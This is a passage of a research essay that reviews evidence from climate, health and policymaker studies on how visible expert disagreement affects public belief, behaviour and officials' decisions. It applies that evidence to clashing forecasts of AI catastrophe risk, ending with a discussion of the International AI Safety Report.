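If the model is right, visible disagreement does damage by reversing the same steps. Critics of AI regulation would then also have a reason to exaggerate the disagreement, and supporters would have a reason to play it down.

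Survey evidence partly supports the model. McCright, Dunlap and Xiao (2013) analysed a nationally representative American survey from March 2012 and confirmed earlier findings that people who see more agreement among scientists are more supportive of climate policy. But people's politics also influenced how much agreement they saw. Some conservatives may conclude that scientists are divided because they already dislike climate policy, which would explain part of the link between perceived disagreement and lower support.

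The psychologist and law professor Dan Kahan disputes the findings of the main experiment. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), he reanalysed the data behind the 2015 model. The original researchers had reported that participants' beliefs and policy support rose slightly between the start and end of the survey. Kahan compared people who had read a consensus message with those who had not. Belief in climate change had risen equally in both groups, and their final support for reducing emissions differed only trivially. On his analysis, the message did not cause the increases, so the experiment supports only the first step of the model.

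Kahan had earlier argued that the messages don't work outside the laboratory either. Between 2003 and 2013, six studies found high agreement among climate scientists, and the film *An Inconvenient Truth* brought the subject to a large audience, yet public belief that humans were changing the climate did not increase. Harris and colleagues reply that belief has gone up since 2010. Neither observation is strong evidence, because many other things affect public opinion over ten years. Opinion could stay flat because a consensus message and an opposing campaign cancelled each other out, or rise for an unrelated reason, such as a run of hot summers.

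Kahan attributes the lack of movement to people answering a question such as "do you believe in climate change?" by saying which side they are on. The Cultural Cognition Project, his research group, compares this to evolution. Americans split evenly over whether they believe in evolution, and the split reflects how central religion is to their identity. The division disappears when they are asked what scientists understand the evidence to show. People can therefore learn what experts think without changing their own opinion. This reaction is more stubborn than the one described at the start of this section, because people don't need a dissenting expert to justify it.

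### What agreement implies about the scientists

People can learn about scientists, as well as the climate, from a consensus message. If 97 out of 100 scientists agree, they may all be skilled enough to have found the truth, or they may share a bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) studied which explanation people infer. They surveyed 2,545 Americans, including a control group of 847 who received no other information. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. For each percentage, they rated their own belief from 0 to 100 and judged the skill and bias of the scientists on both sides.

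In the control group, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. Over the same range, ratings of the scientists in the majority rose by about 7 points for skill and about 5 points for bias. A divided field such as AI risk may therefore seem less skilled but also less biased.

People's opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill, accounted for about 45% of the effect of disagreement on belief. The share was 40% in another sample of 521 people and 9% in one of 1,446, so its size is very uncertain. The results still give the credibility view some support, because disagreement seems to affect beliefs partly by changing what people think of the experts.

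The results also give the view that people pick their own experts its clearest support. Republicans regarded the scientists who disputed climate change as credible, while Democrats thought the opposite. Each party had its own authorities. Yet when the imagined agreement increased, belief rose among both, by roughly similar amounts. People evidently have favourite experts and still take account of how many experts there are on the other side. (This may be specific to the United States. Orchinik and colleagues cite research across 63 countries in which consensus messages worked for liberals but not for other groups.)

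Individual responses again varied widely around the averages. In the control group, more agreement lowered belief overall for 26% of people, and 54% became less convinced when agreement rose from 97% to 99%. Some of them may have found near-unanimity suspicious, but a two-point difference gives people little reason to move a slider, and random movements alone would lower many of the ratings.

Each participant also rated all five levels, which made it obvious to them that the level was supposed to matter. Someone who sees only one figure in the news may react less strongly.

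Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether they could raise people's opinion of the scientists directly. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised both the perceived skill of the majority and belief in climate change by about 2 points. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias raised perceived skill by about as much, but had no clear effect on belief and did little to reduce perceived bias. These gains are small compared with the 12-point difference between a divided field and a nearly unanimous one.

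### Whether a danger exists and how large it is

The climate studies cover two kinds of disagreement. In Aklin and Urpelainen's survey, scientists disagree about whether a danger exists, and in the sea level experiments they disagree about how large it is. When experts disagree about whether a danger exists, people can find one who says that nothing needs to be done. They usually can't when experts disagree only about its size, since a port has a problem whether the sea rises by 10 inches or 40.

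*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* supports the distinction. It describes experiments that separated uncertainty about whether something is hazardous from uncertainty about how large the risk is and how well protective measures work. It concludes that sceptics and activists could use admissions of uncertainty to spread distrust in science, mainly when it is unclear whether the hazard exists.

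Disagreement about the size of a change can still obstruct policy, even when every estimate points in the same direction. In 2010 a scientific panel in North Carolina projected that the sea would rise 39 inches by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. According to Benjamin and Budescu, conservative groups that feared for the local economy campaigned against the projection, and the authorities then banned policies based on it. Benjamin and Budescu think the projection was too precise for such a distant date.

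AI experts disagree both about how large the risk is and about whether a serious risk exists. Hinton and Amodei differ only over its size, whereas LeCun denies that there is a serious risk. The split between the two clusters in Field's survey is also closer to a disagreement about existence, because experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control and those in the other see it as an agent that people cannot control, which is a different kind of thing.

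Forecasts of 1% and 30% could be described as a disagreement about whether the risk exists or about how large it is. Strictly, the experts disagree about its size, since both think there is some risk. But while a 10-inch rise in sea level arrives even if the more optimistic expert is right, an AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. A reader can easily round 1% down to "it won't happen" and conclude that one expert believes in the danger and the other does not. That is a serious mistake when the stakes are this high, because a 1% chance of extinction means more than 80 million deaths in expectation, by the arithmetic Gowers used.

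The wording of a news story could encourage that mistake or prevent it. "Experts are divided over whether AI threatens humanity" suggests that the two forecasts disagree about whether the risk exists, while "Experts put the risk at anything from 1% to 30%" suggests that they disagree about its size. If the climate results carry over, the first wording should reduce support for precautions more. However, none of the experiments above tested both wordings on the same forecasts, and the studies of disagreement about existence and about size also differed in their participants, questions and comparisons.

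AI timelines mostly resemble the sea level forecasts. An expert who expects AI to reach a given level of ability in 2030 and one who expects it in 2050 agree that it will get there, so someone who trusts the later date still has a reason to prepare, though less reason to hurry.

### Why AI has no equivalent of the 97% message

A consensus message about climate change can be both true and persuasive because nearly all climate experts agree. AI experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI, so a true message would have to report a much lower level of agreement. If belief rises with reported agreement at the rate Orchinik and colleagues measured, a message that 60% of experts agree would leave belief about 9 points lower than a message that 97% agree. If Aklin and Urpelainen are right about the effect of dissent, the 60% message could even leave belief lower than no message would.

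It is also less clear what the experts would be agreeing on. A scientist can accept or reject the claim that humans are causing global warming, but a probability becomes such a claim only when someone chooses a threshold. Suppose four experts put the risk from AI at 1%, three at 5%, two at 20% and one at 30%. Then all ten agree that the risk is at least 1%, six that it is at least 5%, and three that it is at least 20%. From the same estimates, a campaigner could truthfully announce that experts unanimously agree the risk is real, and an opponent that 70% of them put it below 20%.

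The claim with the most agreement, that every expert sees some risk, is also the least informative. People who hear it may picture a risk of 30% or one in a million, and can interpret it to fit what they already believed, much as Dieckmann and colleagues' participants did with a range.

The choice of experts also affects what a survey finds and whether people trust it. Harris and colleagues point out that a consensus message depends on the credibility of both the experts and whoever counted them, and some critics accused even the researchers behind the 97% figure of bias. Reasonable changes to the list of experts make little difference when nearly all of them agree, but in a divided field they can change which side has the majority. If a survey counts 50 safety researchers who think the risk is above 10% and 50 other machine learning researchers who think it is below, it will report an even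 split. Adding another 50 of the second group would produce a two-thirds majority for a risk below 10%.

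## Whether conflicting health advice changes what people do

People may trust experts less for contradicting each other without changing what they do. Medicine is a good place to test whether lost trust affects behaviour, because researchers can count how many patients take their tablets or get vaccinated.

Some researchers survey people about the conflicting health advice they have seen and look for links between that advice and their habits. Others run experiments that randomly assign some people to read conflicting advice, which gives much better evidence that the advice caused any difference. But most of these experiments measure intentions, and people often don't do what they intend.

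### A choice between two treatments

In May 2020, Shou and colleagues asked 805 Australian participants to choose between two hypothetical treatments for COVID-19. In two medical experiments, one treatment cured 50% of patients each time. For the other treatment, some participants read that both experiments gave a range of 35% to 65%, and the rest read that one experiment gave 35% and the other 65%. Some people in each group saw the figures presented as the share of patients who would recover, and others saw them presented as the share who would remain ill.

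People generally preferred the treatment with the exact figure, and this preference was stronger when information about the alternative was conflicting than when it was ambiguous. They also trusted the experiments behind the uncertain treatment less, and this gap was also larger when the information conflicted.

The difference between conflict and ambiguity was small, however. For preference, it was roughly 0.16 standard deviations when converted from the test statistic, about half the 0.33 that Zhu and colleagues found when the sources describing a medicine had no stated profession. Shou and colleagues' full model, which also included age, anxiety and attitude to health risks, barely improved predictions of people's preferences. Its pseudo R² was 0.013, where 0 means no improvement.

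The gap between conflict and ambiguity was almost the same whether participants read about recovery or illness. This is hard to reconcile with Smithson's 1999 finding that people avoided conflict when the outcome was good but not when it was bad. One possible reason is that Smithson's participants chose directly between conflicting and ambiguous sources, while Shou and colleagues compared each with an exact figure. The two wordings also described the same outcome, since a treatment that leaves 35% of patients ill cures the other 65%. Shou and colleagues acknowledge that remaining ill is the lack of a gain and not an explicit loss such as death. An AI catastrophe would be an explicit loss, so Smithson's result may still be more relevant to AI risk.

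The people who lost the most trust were not clearly the ones who turned the treatment down. Conflicting advice reduced trust less among people who were comfortable with health risks, but none of the personal characteristics measured changed its effect on preference for the treatment.

### Confusion, backlash and unrelated advice

Rebekah Nagler, who studies health communication at the University of Minnesota, has suggested that conflicting advice could lead people to ignore even the advice that experts agree on, such as eating vegetables and exercising. People who read that wine, fish or coffee is good for them, and then that it is bad, may become confused about what to eat. That confusion may then lead to backlash, a negative attitude to health advice and research in general.

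In the American survey Nagler used, people who had seen more conflicting news about nutrition were more confused and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. The confused people also had more doubts about nutrition guidelines and, as Newswise reported, were slightly less likely to follow advice on healthy living.

A survey can't show that the news caused any of this, because people who see a lot of conflicting advice already differ from others. *Multiple Information Sources and Consequences of Conflicting Information About Medicine Use*, for example, covers 3,355 pregnant women and mothers who had used more than one source of information about medicines. Of those who used two sources, 17% said the information conflicted, compared with 28% of those who used four or more. Women with more chronic diseases also reported more conflict. How hard people look for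 information and how ill they are could both affect whether they follow advice.

In *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch (2023) repeated Nagler's survey with 700 people and reproduced her main results. But people who reported more exposure to conflicting information were more willing to follow both familiar and new health recommendations. Perhaps people who follow health news closely see more contradictions and also take more of its advice.

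The best evidence that conflict affects unrelated advice is an experiment with 2,716 Americans by Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses*. On two occasions about four weeks apart, participants read news stories and social media posts about six subjects:

- screening for breast cancer
- screening for prostate cancer
- vitamin D
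- carbohydrates
- alcohol
- breastfeeding

One group read stories that contained conflicting information, and the other group read stories that did not. Later, both groups saw advertisements from real health campaigns about different behaviours, on which scientists agree. The people who had read conflicting stories resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours. In the researchers' statistical model, this happened because the conflict had produced a backlash against health advice in general.

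People who resist an advertisement recommending exercise may still exercise. The comparison stories also contained no conflict, so vague advice that experts agreed on might have caused the same resentment.

Jesch's own experiments gave weaker results. In one, 200 adults read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. People who read only about the risks were less confused than everyone else, including those who had read nothing. In another, with 700 people, conflicting messages produced more confusion, backlash and negative emotion than neutral ones, but only marginally reduced intentions to follow new recommendations. Jesch concluded that effects on confusion and backlash were common, while effects on intentions were inconsistent and sometimes in the opposite direction.

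### Intentions to follow advice or look for more

Conflicting advice may also make people lose interest in a subject. Harvard Chan School's *Conflicting messages lower people’s desire to share and seek health information* describes a study of 3,920 people who read stories and posts about the same six health subjects. Those who read conflicting versions were less likely to say they would share information or look for more in the next month, whatever the subject. The design is so similar to that of the carry-over study that both findings probably come from the same experiment, which would mean they are not independent.

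Ahn and Kahlor (2022), in *When Experts Offer Conflicting Information*, randomly assigned 304 people to read either conflicting or one-sided information about how COVID-19 spreads. Those who read conflicting information found the evidence more ambiguous. People who found it more ambiguous trusted experts less, were less inclined to look for information and were less willing to follow advice. However, people were not randomly assigned to find the evidence ambiguous. Those who already distrust experts may be quicker to call the evidence unclear, so ambiguity and willingness to follow advice could be linked even if conflicting information had no effect on that willingness.

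Conflicting evidence may make people more likely to avoid health information when they think they have little control over the disease. Zhai, Ou and Nie (2025), in *How evidence conflict affects willingness to avoid health information*, gave Chinese participants an article about screening for thyroid cancer. Among participants who had learned that the disease comes mainly from causes beyond their control, such as their genes, conflicting statistics raised the wish to avoid information about screening from 1.8 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had learned that healthy habits can prevent the disease, conflict made no significant difference. (One passage of the paper apparently swaps the two explanations by mistake.) Even a score of 2.5 is near the bottom of the scale, so people on the whole still wanted the information.

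A contradicted message can still persuade. Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support*, studied 3,809 American women aged 65 or over. Doctors often screen older women for breast cancer more than is useful, and the researchers wanted to know whether messages could increase support for stopping. On a seven-point scale, support for an imaginary older woman stopping was:

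| Messages received | Average support for stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 2.68 |
| Only messages in favour of stopping | 4.17 |
| One in favour of continuing, then one in favour of stopping | 3.87 |

The opposing message removed only about a fifth of the increase, and the results for women's intentions about their own screening were similar. Few women reported confusion or distrust. Part of that reduction may be a reasonable response to the arguments for continuing screening. The message in favour of stopping screening also came last, which may have increased its effect.

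Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested more directly whether trust affects intentions. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Some heard that it was 60% effective. Others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. The two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40%.

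Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard 60%. Lower trust and lower estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness both helped explain why this group became less willing. The estimates seemed to matter slightly more, though the figures are too imprecise to be sure. Losing trust can therefore make people less willing to get a vaccine, but learning that it works less well is also an ordinary reason to lose interest.

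The experiment doesn't show that the range alone protected the representative. The confident version also included a promise that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious version included only a hope that it would. And 40% is closer to the cautious version's range, which started at 50%, than to the confident version's 60%.

### Statins and vaccines

Evidence on actual behaviour is scarcer. In October 2013 the medical journal *The BMJ* published two articles that seemed critical of statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A dispute about side effects followed, and by March 2014 most of Britain's national media had covered it. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) used family doctors' records covering about 7% of the British population to compare what patients did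 after the dispute with projections from earlier trends.

Patients already taking statins became more likely to stop. The odds rose by 11% among those with no history of cardiovascular disease and by 12% among those with one. In practice this was a small change. Patients with no such history failed to renew about 8.1% of their prescriptions over the whole study, and an 11% increase in the odds would raise that to 8.9%. The increase had disappeared after six months.

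The dispute had no detectable effect on whether newly eligible patients started taking statins, perhaps because doctors who had just assessed them could answer the doubts the news had raised. But doctors recorded risk scores for a smaller proportion of patients after the dispute, so the comparison may have left out some people who might have avoided statins.

The study followed real behaviour but can't isolate the effect of disagreement. Patients also heard in the news that statins might cause muscle pain and weakness, which would be a reason to stop taking them even if every expert agreed. Exposure to the coverage wasn't random either, although the sudden change after a long trend makes the coverage a likely cause.

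*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in Czechia. The researchers surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. In March 2021 they showed the survey results to about half of a sample of 2,101 adults. Two weeks later, this group's estimate of doctors' trust was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, and the share who intended to get vaccinated was about 3 points higher.

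People who had seen the results were also more likely to report being vaccinated, and the difference lasted through nine months of surveys. A mistaken belief that experts disagree can therefore stop people from acting. But doctors' trust in the vaccine is also evidence that it is safe and useful, which may explain some of the effect.

Not all research has found such an effect. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, based on studies from December 2021, found that people who perceived more agreement among scientists were much more supportive of vaccination, but found no evidence that this perception caused their support. Timing may explain part of the difference. In March 2021, most Czechs could not yet get a vaccine, so many had time to reconsider. By December, many people who were still unvaccinated had probably made a firm decision.

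### Patients have to choose, but citizens can wait

Participants in Shou and colleagues' study had to choose a treatment, and they could avoid the conflicting evidence by picking the one with an exact figure. Someone who hears one expert put the risk from AI at 1% and another at 30% has no exact figure to choose instead. But they don't have to choose, and can put off forming an opinion without immediate consequences.

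This makes the experiments on treatment choices a poor guide to what people will do about AI. The studies of whether people look for information, share it or avoid it are more relevant, because people can easily lose interest in a dispute that doesn't require them to make a decision. Most people also have little control over whether AI causes a catastrophe, so they resemble the participants who thought they could not prevent thyroid cancer. Those participants were more inclined to avoid information when the evidence conflicted.

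If conflicting AI forecasts have the same effect as conflicting health advice, readers may skip the next article without becoming less worried. Undecided people are also unlikely to write to a politician or change their vote over AI, so their indecision can affect policy even if it does the individual no harm. But people might lose interest just as much when experts agree on a range of estimates, which the studies of information seeking did not test.

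The statin dispute suggests that news coverage has only a small and temporary effect on behaviour. However, statin users had a prescription to renew and a doctor to consult, and the most intense coverage lasted six months. The dispute over AI has gone on for years, and few people know an AI researcher they could ask. Repeated exposure might matter more than any single pair of conflicting forecasts, as it may have for the people who read conflicting health stories on two occasions.

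Carry-over could also affect advice that AI experts agree on. Someone tired of arguments about extinction might pay less attention to a warning about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone. If they then skip a simple precaution, such as calling the relative back, they could lose money straight away. The health experiments make this plausible, but they tested carry-over from one kind of health advice to another. Backlash against forecasts of catastrophe may not extend to practical advice about fraud.

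## Whether policymakers react as the public does

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, patients or people recruited online. The officials who will decide what to do about AI have more practice with uncertain advice, and they have to defend their decisions afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites studies in which officials and the public showed similar psychological tendencies. It also cites arguments that national security officials should be less biased than other people, and findings of biases that only officials had.

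Two experiments at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris come closest to testing how officials react to disagreement. In the first, two experts contradicted each other about the contents of an urn. In the second, climate models gave different projections of global warming.

### Two experts and an urn

For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 attendees of the conference, from 49 countries. The paper calls them all policymakers, but only 43 were negotiators. Most of the others were researchers or represented campaign groups.

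Participants chose which of two urns to bet on, or said they had no preference, and also chose whether to bet on a red or a black ball. A correct bet paid €50, though only one participant in 50 would play for real money. One urn always held 50 red and 50 black balls. In some choices the other urn was ambiguous, with 100 balls in unknown proportions. In others, one expert said that every ball in the other urn was red, and another expert said that every ball was black. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records.

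Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan.

| Preference | Policymakers, ambiguous urn | Policymakers, conflicting experts | Students, ambiguous urn | Students, conflicting experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The urn with known odds | 57.5% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
| Neither | 27.5% | 29% | 21% | 31% |
| The uncertain urn | 15% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

The policymakers disliked uncertainty, though less than the students did. Neither group disliked conflicting experts more than having no information. Twelve policymakers avoided only the ambiguous urn and seven avoided only the one with conflicting experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

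This supports the view that people combine forecasts and largely ignore the conflict, and it resembles what Smithson and colleagues found when art experts disagreed. But nobody had to choose between the ambiguous urn and the conflicting experts, and other participants showed the strongest conflict aversion when making that kind of choice. The two options were also not matched, because the ambiguous urn came without experts. And a participant who trusted one expert more could bet on that expert's colour. An official who hears forecasts of 1% and 30% for an AI catastrophe cannot do this, because the catastrophe is bad whichever expert is right.

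Some policymakers seem to have trouble combining two extreme possibilities. In another test, a coin toss decided whether all the balls in an urn were red or all were black, so the chance of winning was 50%, the same as with the ordinary urn. Only 35% of the negotiators were indifferent between the two urns, compared with 70% of the other participants. Averaging two contradictory forecasts requires much the same reasoning. However, people's reactions to the coin toss indicated less well whether they disliked ambiguity than their reactions to the conflicting experts did, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably isn't the main reason officials avoid uncertain bets.

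### Thirty climate models

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, used a larger sample of 217 people at the same conference, about half of them negotiators. (The samples overlap, because the people who bet on urns had first answered these climate questions.)

Participants estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2°C and 3°C, between 3°C and 4°C, or above 4°C. They then saw what 30 climate models projected for a particular path of emissions, and estimated the probabilities again for that path. A third saw only a box that covered the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the average. Another third also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and the rest saw a dot for every model.

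The box alone resembles a range that experts share, while the version with every dot resembles a set of precise but conflicting forecasts. Because both show about the same spread, this is the closest anyone has come to testing a matched pair on climate negotiators.

Showing the disagreement did not appear to reduce credibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the information's credibility at 4.8 when they saw every model and 4.6 when they saw only the box. These averages are imprecise because each group had only about 70 people, but by a rough calculation from the standard deviations, the largest plausible loss is 0.3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The two bloggers who contradicted each other in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment lost about 0.8.

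People who saw every model were also more likely to move their estimates towards the projections. This evidence is weaker, because the effect was significant on only one of the researchers' measures. The effect was absent among business school students who answered the same questions at a simulated climate negotiation. Bosetti and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test graphics on the people who will use them, although the difference between the two groups was borderline.

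Thirty forecasts plotted as dots on a chart may cause less distrust than two disagreeing experts because a reader can see where most of the dots cluster. A climate model also has no motives to suspect. The climate result may be a fair guide to how officials react to a chart of 30 AI experts' forecasts, but it is a weaker guide to how they react when two witnesses contradict each other at a hearing.

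The participants' own opinions mattered much more than the format. Only 19% adopted the projections almost exactly, and 18% did not change their estimates at all. On average, participants' second estimates were closer to their first estimates than to the projections. The students changed their estimates more, even though they had started with similar beliefs.

Policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than students were, which may be part of the reason. Negotiators stayed further from the projections than the other participants in Paris did, and Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may be reluctant to give figures that depart from their country's position. Such officials could appear unaffected by expert disagreement because expert forecasts have little effect on them.

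Officials' expectations can also differ from the policies they adopt. Before seeing the projections, the typical participant gave an 8% chance that warming would stay below 2°C if countries kept their existing pledges. The conference then adopted the goal of keeping warming "well below 2°C". An official who thinks an outcome is unlikely may still commit a government to it, or may see the low probability as a reason to promise more.

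### Exact numbers and imprecise evidence

Other experiments on officials did not include disagreement between experts, but they tested how officials react to exact numbers and to imprecise evidence. Both reactions are relevant because a matched pair compares exact figures from experts with a range the experts share.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, at two American military colleges. In one experiment, officials considered decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read intelligence estimates in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages, such as 65%. They then rated their support for the operation and for waiting for more information.

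Numerical estimates tended to make people more cautious, although critics had worried that exact figures would look scientific and encourage officials to take risks. All three groups of participants saw one version of the hostage rescue, with middling odds of success. On a seven-point scale, numbers lowered support for the rescue by 0.9 points in the first group of officials, 0.8 in the second and 1.0 among people recruited online. In the second group of officials, numbers also raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1.

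Officials and the public responded less similarly in the other scenarios, which only the first group of officials and the online participants saw. Averaged across these scenarios, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points among the online participants but by only 0.1 among the officials, which was not significantly different from zero.

These results make it harder to tell what causes an official's reaction to a real dispute. The numbers alone may make someone who reads "1%" and "30%" more cautious than someone who reads that "experts are divided". Caution is also easier to define for a hostage rescue, where it means not sending soldiers. In AI policy, a cautious official might hesitate to impose a costly regulation or to let a company release a powerful model.

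Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined how people react to imprecise findings. Of their 400 respondents, 21% were policymakers and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes. Most came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of hypothetical studies and then estimated again.

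The researchers measured k, which, like weight of advice, is the share of the distance between a person's estimate and a study's result that the person moved. Under Bayes' rule, k should be smaller when the study is less precise. For example, an official might expect enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points and then see a study that reports a rise of 4. If the official's estimate and the study are equally precise, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's standard error is twice as large, k falls to 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4. Respondents reacted less to the width of the confidence intervals than Bayes' rule implies. They also ended up too sure, with ranges 31% narrower than the rule would give.

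Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in these biases between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. Their sample included only about 84 policymakers, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. But at the start, policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they were less familiar with the programmes.

If officials neglect imprecision in the same way when they read about AI, they may take a range that experts agree on, such as "between 1% and 30%", to mean roughly 15%, and feel surer of that figure than the experts are. Two clashing forecasts would be harder to mistake for a single precise one, so disagreement could give officials a more accurate idea of how little anyone knows. No experiment has tested this.

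*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians treated imprecise estimates as less informative than precise ones, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative.

Vivalt and Coville's respondents also gave more weight to good news than to bad. Policymakers who did the same with AI risk would move further towards the 1% forecast than the 30% one, the opposite of what some insurers did with hurricanes. But the good news in the experiment was that a development programme worked, and many respondents ran such programmes for a living. An official whose job is to attract AI companies might therefore be more likely to react this way than one responsible for civil defence.

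### Individuals and institutions

Officials' intuitions about uncertainty are not obviously better than other people's. Friedman collected more than 63,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. People recruited online were about as overconfident.

However, the officials answered the survey individually. Friedman also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a division of Canada's intelligence service, which found them underconfident. An institution's written forecasts can evidently have different faults from its employees' first impressions. Officials can also respond to conflicting experts in ways that a newspaper reader can't, whatever they privately feel about the conflict.

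One response is to question the experts and settle on a figure. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and other accounts say he concluded it was about 50-50. He apparently pooled the estimates, and the disagreement didn't stop him from acting. But he described his reasoning on television after the raid had succeeded, and the estimates were fairly close. The odds implied by 60% are about twice those implied by 40%, whereas the odds implied by 30% are 42 times those implied by 1%.

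### Commissioning a synthesis

Officials can also ask for more research. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists standing advisory groups and expert networks among the bodies that departments consult in a crisis.

Disagreement can make such research more valuable. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100, and a precaution that removes the risk entirely would cost 10. One expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 30%, and an official finds them equally believable. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 15.5, so the official should pay 10 for the precaution.

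If a study could first establish which expert is right, half the time it would support the 1% forecast, and the official would do nothing, at an expected cost of 1. Otherwise the official would pay 10. The average cost would be 5.5 rather than 10, so the study is worth up to 4.5. If the experts had instead agreed on a range of 1% to 30%, with every value equally likely, a study that found the true value would be worth only about 1.4, because it would change the decision less than a third of the time and would save less when it did.

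An official has a better reason to wait when experts clash, if research can settle the dispute before the danger arrives. That is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to study. A synthesis that only describes the disagreement more carefully would not justify waiting, and the delay could be harmful.

A synthesis can have political value even if it doesn't settle the disagreement among experts. Stocker says in *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators* that the key statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are powerful because member countries formally approved the wording by consensus. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as one scientist's opinion.

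Wording that everyone accepts can hide what the experts think. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount how America's military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, then told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The invasion failed. Two advisers who openly disagreed, one saying 20% and the other 40%, would have informed Kennedy better than the agreed phrase did.

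### Reasons to wait and reasons to act

Some politicians discount expert advice because experts disagree. Anne Glover, then chief scientific adviser to the European Commission, said she had met leading European politicians who preferred to do without science advisers because "scientists never agree", according to the mathematics magazine Plus. Her account fits the view that open disagreement damages experts' credibility. Glover responded by emphasising what scientists agree on. Moore and MacKenzie, in *Policymaking During Crises*, argue instead that diversity and disagreement among advisers can help governments manage the politics of expert advice.

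The politicians' remark may also have been an excuse. Officials must justify their decisions in public, and when experts disagree, both officials and their critics can cite one, whatever the decision. Companies can object to expensive rules by citing an expert who put the risk at 1%, and a minister who did nothing will have to explain after a disaster why the government ignored a named expert's 30% forecast. If the experts had agreed on a range, neither group of critics could quote an expert who had clearly said the minister was wrong.

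Disagreement can support precaution as well as delay. Berger and Bosetti point to climate models in which a dislike of ambiguity leads to larger cuts in emissions when experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a precaution now costs 20 and the catastrophe costs 100. An official who averages forecasts of 1% and 30% expects to lose 15.5 by doing nothing, and so rejects the precaution. An official who gives the 30% forecast a weight of 0.7 acts on a probability of 21.3%, and so accepts it.

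The same caution can lead officials to reject a policy when experts disagree about whether it would work. If one adviser says a treaty to slow AI development would remove most of the risk and another says countries would secretly ignore it, an official who gives more weight to the worse forecast will doubt that the treaty is worth its drawbacks. So knowing that officials dislike conflicting advice is not enough to predict whether they will regulate.

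Advisers can't leave all the judgments to politicians. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* argues that useful advice requires subjective judgments under uncertainty and disagreement, as well as judgments about goals and values, even though the public expects advisers to be neutral. A panel on AI risk makes such a judgment when it decides whether to report estimates of 1% and 30% separately or combine them.

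### An official synthesis on AI

Governments have already commissioned a synthesis of this sort for AI. The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. Thirty countries nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers had full control over the content. The report therefore lacks the government approval that Stocker credits for the climate panel's influence, though its writers had less need to soften disagreements.

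The writers gave no numbers when they described how experts disagree about the danger that people might lose control of AI. Some experts consider this implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it is modestly likely but severe enough to warrant attention. Officials can see from this conflicting message that experts are divided, but because it is in words, an official could take "likely" to mean 55% or 90%, and "modest" is as easy to misread as "a fair chance".

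This creates a dilemma for governments. Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. One government could cite the first risk to delay regulation, and another could cite the second to introduce it. Either might have decided on other grounds, such as competition with a rival country or pressure from voters, so an official's stated reason is weak evidence of how the disagreement affected the decision.

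## How audiences have responded to divergent AI forecasts

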